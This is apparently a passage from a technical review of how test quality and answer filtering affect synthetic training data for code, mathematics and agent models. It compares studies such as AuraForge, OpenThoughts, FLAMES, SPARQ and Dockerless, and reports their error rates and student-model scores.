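| *AuraForge* | A secure solution that the tests reject | False reject |

The difference comes from what the tests are looking for. In *AuraForge*, a test is positive when it reports a security hole.

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, needed better tests before training models to write faster programs. They used DeepMind's Code Contests, a collection of competition problems with many human solutions marked as correct or incorrect. A model wrote programs to generate new inputs. The researchers ran correct human solutions on these inputs and used the outputs the solutions agreed on as the expected outputs, so no model had to predict them.

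They examined the effect on 257 problems. The original tests accepted 8.27% of the wrong solutions on average, and the new tests reduced this to 2.11%. But the share of correct solutions that passed fell from 99.99% to 89.98%. This share did not change on 121 problems, but it fell by more than 50 percentage points on 20, including one where it fell by almost 90.

The researchers then read individual cases to find out why. The table shows four of them.

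| Problem | Wrong solutions accepted, before and after | Correct solutions accepted, before and after | Cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 32.9%, then 0% | 100%, then 98.3% | Three "correct" solutions had a real bug |
| 20 | 0%, then 0% | 100%, then 92.7% | Real bugs that the old tests had missed |
| 67 | 5.3%, then 0% | 100%, then 11.8% | Inputs so large that most correct programs ran out of time |
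| 97 | 27.6%, then 0% | 100%, then 48.0% | An input that broke the problem's own rules |

Some of the apparent false rejects are therefore correct rejections, which makes 10% an upper estimate. In problems 67 and 97, though, the tests were at fault. Those tests took their expected outputs from working programs, so even a reliable source of outputs doesn't prevent false rejects.

On average, the new tests are still better for filtering. The original tests were 12 times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one, and the new ones are 43 times as likely. For a problem that a teacher solves 20% of the time, the precision formula from the first section gives a precision of 75% with the original tests and 91% with the new ones, assuming that the teacher makes the same kinds of mistakes as people. The drawback is concentrated in the few problems where almost every correct solution fails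 the new tests.

Chambon and colleagues used the human solutions to limit that drawback. They removed a new test if more than 20% of the correct solutions timed out on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave a different answer. They then dropped any problem whose remaining tests rejected more than 25% of the correct solutions or accepted more than 5% of the wrong ones. This reduced the collection from 3,928 problems to 3,061.

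Cohere avoided stricter limits, warning that these would bias the data towards easier problems. On one hard problem, the new tests cut false accepts from 20.3% to 3.0% but also rejected 19.5% of correct solutions. Capping such rejections at 10% would have excluded the problem, even though better tests help most on hard problems like this.

### When the human tests are worse

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AuraForge*, studied tests that check whether code is secure. They removed a feature from real software projects and had AI agents reimplement it. Each feature had once contained a security hole, which its maintainers later fixed. Hidden tests then checked whether the agent's version had a hole too.

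For 347 of these tasks, the researchers had two sets of security tests, one from the project's maintainers and one written by a model. They compared the two on 2,450 agent-written solutions that worked as requested.

| | Maintainers' tests | Model-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable solutions rejected (of 1,815) | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Secure solutions rejected (of 635) | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| Tasks where every secure solution was rejected (of 183) | 33 | 4 |

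The model-written tests caught as many holes as the maintainers' tests, with about a sixth of the false rejects. Of the maintainers' 106 false rejects, 68 came from tests that required some detail of their own fix.

One case involves markdownify, a tool that converts web pages to plain text with simple formatting marks. It turned a heading tag such as `<h3>` into a line with three # signs, and it accepted any number in the tag, so a tag like `<h2000000000>` could make it try to write two billion # signs and run out of memory. The maintainers' fix treated any number above 6 as 6, and their test required that. Four agent solutions converted the text of such tags without making it a heading, which also stops the attack, but they failed the maintainers' test. All four passed the model-written tests, which checked that the output stayed short.

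The model was told to test whether the attack works and to ignore how a program prevents it. Each set of tests had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the maintainers' fix. The pipeline dropped tasks for which the model could not write reliable tests. Cohere's pipeline had no such pair of programs for checking its tests.

The error rates depend partly on how the researchers decided which solutions were secure. When the two sets of tests agreed, the researchers accepted the result, so they would have missed any mistake common to both. For the 179 disagreements, a language model attacked each solution and judged the result. The researchers checked 33 of these judgments by hand and overturned two. Errors at that rate are far too few to explain the gap between 16.7% and 2.8%, but both figures may be somewhat too low.

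Wang and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on solutions that passed each kind of test. With the model-written tests, the share of tasks solved with working code rose by 19.7 points on average, and the share solved with code that was also secure rose by 6.2. With the maintainers' tests, the gains were 14.9 and 4.4 points. Fewer false rejects may have helped, but the model-written tests covered 679 tasks and the maintainers' tests covered only 431, so the extra tasks may account for some or all of the difference.

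### Is there a ceiling?

The verification ceiling exists in the sense that drawing more solutions doesn't make the accepted ones more accurate. The Cohere experiments do not establish the stronger claim, that the ability of the model writing the tests limits how good the student can become. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the minimal, structured and contrastive tests, and changing only the prompt raised the student's score by 4 points, so the minimal tests were well short of what DeepSeek-V3 could write. A direct experiment would keep the problems and solutions fixed and have models of varying ability write the tests.

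*AuraForge* also suggests that tests written by a model can be as good as a person's if there is something reliable to check them against. Such a check is hard to find for invented problems, which have neither a maintainers' fix nor a pool of human solutions, so the ceiling may be real for them.

Gureja and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmarks measure only whether code works, and that they used the filtered data only for fine-tuning. They did not try reinforcement learning, where a false reject penalises a correct program every time the model writes it.

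Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, tried a version of the relaxed threshold in that setting. They first improved the tests. A model wrote programs that were nearly right, then wrote tests to expose their faults. The expected outputs came from a reference solution, and the researchers selected tests that caught different mistakes. They then replaced the usual all-or-nothing reward with a graded one:

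- a program that passes every test earns 1.1
- a program that passes none earns −0.1
- any other program earns a tenth of the fraction it passes

Under this rule, a program that passes nine of ten tests gets a reward of 0.09. A correct program that fails one faulty test therefore loses almost all of its reward, but it gets more than a program that fails every test.

They trained Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than Cohere's, on about 3,300 competition problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench. With the problems' original tests, it scored 65.41%. The better tests raised this to 67.84%, and the graded reward to 68.39%. On a second benchmark, made up of Codeforces problems, the graded reward made almost no difference (38.50% compared with 38.47%). Partial credit this small could not have helped much, and a more generous version might reward programs that are simply wrong.

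## OpenThoughts and FLAMES: models trained with and without filtering

The Cohere team mostly compared filters of different strictness. A more basic test is to train one model on filtered data and another on the same data unfiltered. Several projects have done this, and their results conflict on whether removing wrong labels improves the trained model.

### Verification at two student sizes

OpenThoughts is an open project that builds training data for reasoning models, which write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. One of its early datasets, OpenThoughts-114K, pairs 114,000 questions with traces by DeepSeek-R1. About 89,000 are in mathematics and 20,000 in programming. The team compared mathematics answers with known ones, ran programs on unit tests, and discarded traces with wrong answers.

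Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) later measured the effect of this check in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*. They trained student models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on the dataset, and again on a version without the check. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Student | Training data | Programming | Mathematics | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Verified | 21.8 | 62.0 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
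| 7B | Unverified | 24.2 | 64.6 | 46.9 | 45.0 |
| 32B | Verified | 45.8 | 83.7 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| 32B | Unverified | 43.8 | 81.4 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

With verification, the small student scored 3.1 points lower and the large one 2.4 points higher. Each difference has the same sign in all three subjects and is several times the reported standard errors. But the comparison covers one dataset and two students, and the team concludes only that verification "may hurt" the smaller one. Verification removes examples, so the unverified set was presumably larger, and the small student may have benefited from the extra data.

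The checks also had faults. Some questions ask for a proof, which a script that compares final answers cannot grade. Removing these questions should have made the check more accurate, but the 7B student's average fell from 41.9 to 39.4. (The paper's caption gives the loss as 5.6 points, which doesn't match its averages.) The drop may be due to chance, since it came almost entirely from programming, where the standard error was 2.9 points.

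A stricter script lowered scores more. When the team used a language model to extract and judge the mathematics answers, all 114,000 examples stayed in the dataset. Math-Verify, a tool that extracts and compares answers by rule, kept only 83,000. Under the same grading, the student trained on the smaller set scored 22.7% on the 2025 AIME problems and 82.2% on a set of MATH problems, while the student trained on the full set scored 44.0% and 89.0%. Math-Verify probably discarded many correct answers in unusual formats, though losing 31,000 examples may explain part of the drop.

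The team also tried an execution filter. They had GPT-4o mini write a unit test for every answer that contained Python in a set of 45,000 questions and answers, and dropped the answers that failed. They trained the 7B student separately on 16,000 filtered examples and 16,000 random ones. The student trained on random examples scored higher on all three programming benchmarks, with 38.5 against 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, 10.7 against 9.4 on CodeElo and 13.5 against 10.4 on Codeforces problems. This is weak evidence against execution filters in general, because the tests were minimal, and Cohere's audit found that minimal tests barely separate right programs from wrong ones. But a filter that errs at random should do no harm when the training sets are the same size, so this one probably removed useful examples, perhaps the harder ones.

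### Why OpenThoughts3 dropped the check

For the project's next dataset, Guha and colleagues compared answer filters more systematically. In each subject, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and trained the 7B student on 31,600 of the answers that survived. As baselines they used a random 31,600 and the full 63,200. These are the results for the mathematics data:

| Rule | Examples | Average score |
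|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 63,200 | 41.9 |
| Keep a random half | 31,600 | 41.6 |
| Keep the shortest answers | 31,600 | 41.1 |
| Remove answers not in English | 31,600 | 41.1 |
| Keep answers that a GPT model judges correct | 31,600 | 40.0 |
| Remove answers with long paragraphs | 31,600 | 38.0 |

For programming, the best filter was a simple classifier trained to tell DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o mini's, and for science it was a rule that kept the longest answers. In every subject, training on all the answers worked about as well as training on those the best filter kept. The team therefore dropped answer filtering, and the final dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million unverified examples. They did filter the questions, and in mathematics and programming, selecting those that a model rated as difficult, or that drew long responses, raised scores by 4% to 6% compared with choosing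 questions at random.

All of these runs used the 7B student, and verification had already failed to help at that size. The earlier 32B result suggests that verification might have helped a larger student.

### The price of coverage

In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) at Amazon studied the same choice for synthetic mathematics problems. A Qwen model wrote 150,000 problems modelled on those in GSM8K and MATH, and a smaller Qwen model wrote three solutions to each. The problems had no reference answers, so the team tried six rules for choosing which problems and solutions to use. They trained DeepSeekMath-7B on the data each rule selected, then repeated the training with every set cut to 45,000 examples.

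| Rule | Problems kept | GSM8K | MATH | Average | Average at 45,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 82.9 | 56.4 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Drop "unsolvable" problems, keep the solution a reward model prefers | 70,000 | 84.5 | 57.9 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| Drop "unsolvable" problems, keep the first solution | 70,000 | 84.1 | 58.2 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| At least two answers agree | 90,000 | 84.5 | 59.4 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
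| No filter, keep the first solution | 150,000 | 84.8 | 61.1 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| Majority answer, or the first solution if there is no majority | 150,000 | 86.4 | 60.9 | 73.7 | 69.8 |

These rules compare the final answers of solutions written as text, and none of them runs code. The most similar execution filter is the vote in rStar-Coder.

The average score rises with the number of problems kept, regardless of the filtering rule. The strictest rule has the most reliable answers but gives the lowest score. With 45,000 examples each, the averages all fall between 69.1 and 69.8. The test sets have 1,319 and 5,000 problems, which gives each average a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the rules are effectively tied.

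The wrong answers mattered little. The three solutions to each of the 60,000 problems without a majority end in different answers, so at most one can be right, and the first is right at most a third of the time on average. At least 40,000 of the 150,000 examples, or 27%, therefore have wrong answers, unless the script treated equivalent answers as different. Yet adding these problems to the 90,000 with a majority raised the average from 72.0 to 73.7. Many of the added problems are probably hard, and a solution with a wrong answer can still contain a lot of sound working.

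A filter's effect at a fixed budget therefore has two parts. Suppose it keeps a share y of the examples and improves the student by g points when the filtered and unfiltered sets are the same size. If each doubling of the data adds s points, the filter pays off only when

g > s × log₂(1/y)

In this experiment, the student scored 69.6 when trained on 45,000 unfiltered examples and 73.0 when trained on 150,000, so s, the gain per doubling of the data, is about 2 points. The strictest rule keeps 30% of the problems. To match the full unfiltered set, it would have to raise the student's score by about 3.4 points over unfiltered data of the same size, but it raises the score by 0.1.

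A builder could restore the lost volume by generating more problems, but this would require many more solutions. The strictest rule used 450,000 solutions to produce 45,000 examples, or ten per example, while the unfiltered method needs only one. Seegmiller and colleagues chose the unfiltered method for the rest of their work because it needed fewer solutions and scored almost as well as the best rule.

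FLAMES also argues that accuracy matters when coverage is the same, since the majority rule with a fallback beat the unfiltered method by 0.7 points on the same 150,000 problems. But all of that gain came from GSM8K, where it amounts to about 21 test problems, and the MATH score fell slightly.

The filter for "unsolvable" problems had a more obvious flaw. When the team ran it on 500 human-written MATH test problems, it rejected 30% of them.

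| Difficulty | Real problems | Rejected as unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 43 | 14% |
| Level 2 | 90 | 17% |
| Level 3 | 105 | 23% |
| Level 4 | 128 | 31% |
| Level 5 | 134 | 49% |

The judge was the same small Qwen model that wrote the solutions, and it seems to have often classified problems that were hard for it as having no answer.

### When the filter removes easy examples

The amount of data also mattered for a filter that removes easy examples instead of wrong ones. In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had a Gemma model invent problems and a smaller one, Gemma 2 9B, attempt each problem 16 times. They kept the problems that the smaller model solved 10% to 90% of the time and trained it on all of its successful attempts. As in ordinary rejection sampling, easy problems supplied more examples, so they tried removing 75% of the examples for problems with a solve rate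 of at least 50%.

With 100,000 invented problems, this raised the score by only 0.075%. With 300,000 problems, it cut the training set from 500,000 examples to 350,000 and lowered the score. Havrilla and colleagues suggest that a small dataset has too many easy problems and too few hard ones, whereas a large one already has enough hard problems.

They also checked the invented problems against answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that problems with low solve rates more often had a wrong intended answer. Even so, with about 32,000 examples in each set, a student trained mostly on hard problems scored over 2.5 points higher on MATH than one trained mostly on easy ones. The benefit of harder problems apparently outweighed the harm from the additional wrong answers.

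### Experiments where filtering helped

Filtering gave better results in code and tool use. In the *SelfCodeAlign* experiment from the first section, training on passing responses beat training on a random selection of the same size by 3.6 points. A model trained on random responses to all 27,700 tasks scored the same as the one trained on the smaller random selection, which covered 15,600. So s in the formula is about zero here, and the loss of volume doesn't reduce the gain from filtering.

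HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, though, so the gap is six problems, or about one standard error. Two other results also favor filtering. APIGen's scores fell when the team added the rejected pairs back, and Cohere's student model did better when trained on passing solutions than on failing solutions to the same problems.

Several comparisons from 2026 involve agents, which carry out a task over many steps, such as configuring a server through typed commands. The training examples are trajectories, complete records of the steps and their results. *CLI-Universe* (2026) compared training Qwen3-32B on all the collected trajectories with training it on only those that passed every test. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) made the same comparison for two kinds of invented terminal task, one harder than the other, and *Harness-Zero* (2026) made it for spreadsheet tasks, using a few hundred trajectories.

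*Dockerless* (2026) checks bug fixes without running them. It scores trajectories with a trained model, which avoids setting up each software project. The paper reports the effect of keeping the 4,000 best of 16,000 trajectories.

| Study | Filtered examples | Score | All examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CLI-Universe* | 6,000 | 33.4 | 10,000 | 28.2 |
| *Terminal-Universe*, harder tasks | 3,500 | 55.4 | 7,100 | 53.2 |
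| *Terminal-Universe*, easier tasks | 25,400 | 56.4 | 35,100 | 56.0 |
| *Harness-Zero* | 487 | 44.0 | 691 | 43.0 |
| *Dockerless*, bug fixes in Python | 4,000 | 60.6 | 16,000 | 58.8 |

In every row, the filtered set is smaller and the model trained on it scores higher. Most of the gaps are small, and those for the terminal tasks in *Terminal-Universe* are close to or below the reported spread of 2 to 3 points. At the least, one could claim that filtering saved training time without lowering scores. *CLI-Universe* reports a stronger result and attributes the gap to noise in failed and incomplete trajectories.

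The *Dockerless* experiment includes the best control, a student trained on a random 4,000 trajectories. It scored 58.2 on the same bug fixes, 2.4 points below the student trained on the filtered set. On a benchmark in several programming languages, the student scored 47.7 when trained on the filtered set, 44.3 on the random 4,000 and 41.3 on all 16,000, no better than with no training.

Unfiltered data also hurt a model trained on its own answers. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had Qwen3-4B write solutions and then judge them several times in three ways, without running any code. They kept a solution only if every verdict was favourable. The model scored lower on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems after training on its unfiltered programs, but improved after training on the filtered ones.

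In mathematics, the strictest setting worked best, but only with eight solutions per problem. With few solutions, strict judging left too little data. Lee and Liang also cite a project in which a model improved at programming by training on its own unchecked output, so even this result is not settled.

### What could explain the difference

Some of the disagreement about filtering comes from what each experiment holds fixed. In the FLAMES results, filtering hurts when the number of generated problems is fixed and makes little difference when the number of training examples is fixed. In *SelfCodeAlign* and *Dockerless*, it helps in both comparisons. Dataset size therefore explains why filtering can hurt by discarding data, but not why a more accurate dataset of the same size helps in some projects and not in others.

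When an answer fails, a filter can discard the problem or look for a better answer to it. Seegmiller and colleagues tested both. Choosing the majority answer and keeping every problem gained 0.7 points over no filter, while dropping the problems without a majority lost 1.0. Cohere's comparison also isolates the effect of the answers, because it used identical problems, and the better answers raised the score by 3 points. These results favour repairing an example over dropping it, but the test that compared both within a single project ran each rule only once and found small differences.

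Replacement is still risky when no answer is right, as with the failed solutions that rStar-Coder's builders kept.

A filter for correctness also removes unfinished responses, which may do more harm than wrong ones. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) compares three training sets for models that answer questions about images: all responses, only those that contained an answer, and only those with the right answer. Keeping only responses that contained an answer raised accuracy by 2.9 points over no filter. Also requiring the answer to be right added 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.2.

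So most of the benefit came from a check that did not test correctness. The set of correct answers was smaller (1,163 examples compared with 1,645), and the team did not compare sets of equal size, so correctness may add more than 0.8 points. Agent trajectories often stop halfway, so the same effect may account for part of the gains in the table above.

**The strength of the teacher.** A filter has more to remove when the teacher is often wrong. The filter in the thousand-problem example is 9.5 times as likely to keep a correct answer as a wrong one. It would raise the share of correct answers from 24% to 75% for a weak teacher, but only from 90% to 99% for a strong one. *SelfCodeAlign* had a 7-billion-parameter model write its own training data, and the model passed its own tests about 24% of the time. OpenThoughts used DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

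The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026), a teacher model wrote questions and answers about unfamiliar software projects. Removing the filter from this data lowered the student's score by 7.0% and 16.1% for two projects but 1.9% and 2.5% for two others. The researchers think the teacher misused a project's own functions more often when the project was complex.

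The FLAMES teacher is a counterexample. It gave three different answers to 40% of the problems, so it was often wrong, yet filtering had no effect when the training sets were the same size. A direct test would apply the same filter to the output of a weak teacher and a strong one, then train the same student on each.

If an API call has a wrong argument, the example contains little else to learn from, but a reasoning trace may run to thousands of words, most of them sound, before a slip near the end. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that a stronger model's traces can be better training data than correct solutions written by people, even when the traces reach wrong answers.

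A correctness filter also leaves shorter traces, because long traces tend to belong to hard problems. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 traces with training on only the 421 that reached the right answer. The model trained on the full set scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME problems and 53.3% on another contest, compared with 43.3% and 33.3% for the one trained on correct traces. The filter had removed mostly long attempts at difficult problems. However, the sets differ in size, and each contest has only about 30 problems, so the AIME gap is two problems.

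Guha and colleagues found that trace length itself affects the student's performance. When they removed traces longer than 8,192 tokens from a set of 12,000, the student's average fell from 51.4 to 42.3. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it fell to 34.2. These cuts also shrank the dataset.

Length cannot be the whole explanation, because agent trajectories are also long and filtering helped there. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, their follow-up project on agents, that keeping the trajectories with more steps improved the training data. Length and correctness may both be worth selecting for, but none of these experiments varies one while holding the other fixed.

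Of the projects here, only OpenThoughts compared students of different sizes on the same reasoning data, and its larger student gained from verification. *CLI-Universe* is consistent with this, since its 32B student gained 5.2 points. But much smaller students also gained in *SelfCodeAlign* and in Lee and Liang's experiments, and when the APIGen team added rejected calls back, the 1B model lost more than the 7B one. *TREK* (2026) suggests the opposite of the OpenThoughts pattern but does not test it: larger students could make use of a teacher's near misses, while smaller ones need verified traces.

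Builders often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which could correct what a model learned from wrong examples. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) covers hundreds of fine-tuning runs on one 1-billion-parameter model, with problems from GSM8K. The model's accuracy after fine-tuning was almost unrelated to its accuracy after reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that builders may not need to check every intermediate step in synthetic traces, as long as the reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers. They tested only one small model on easy problems, and their advice relies on the reward to do the checking.
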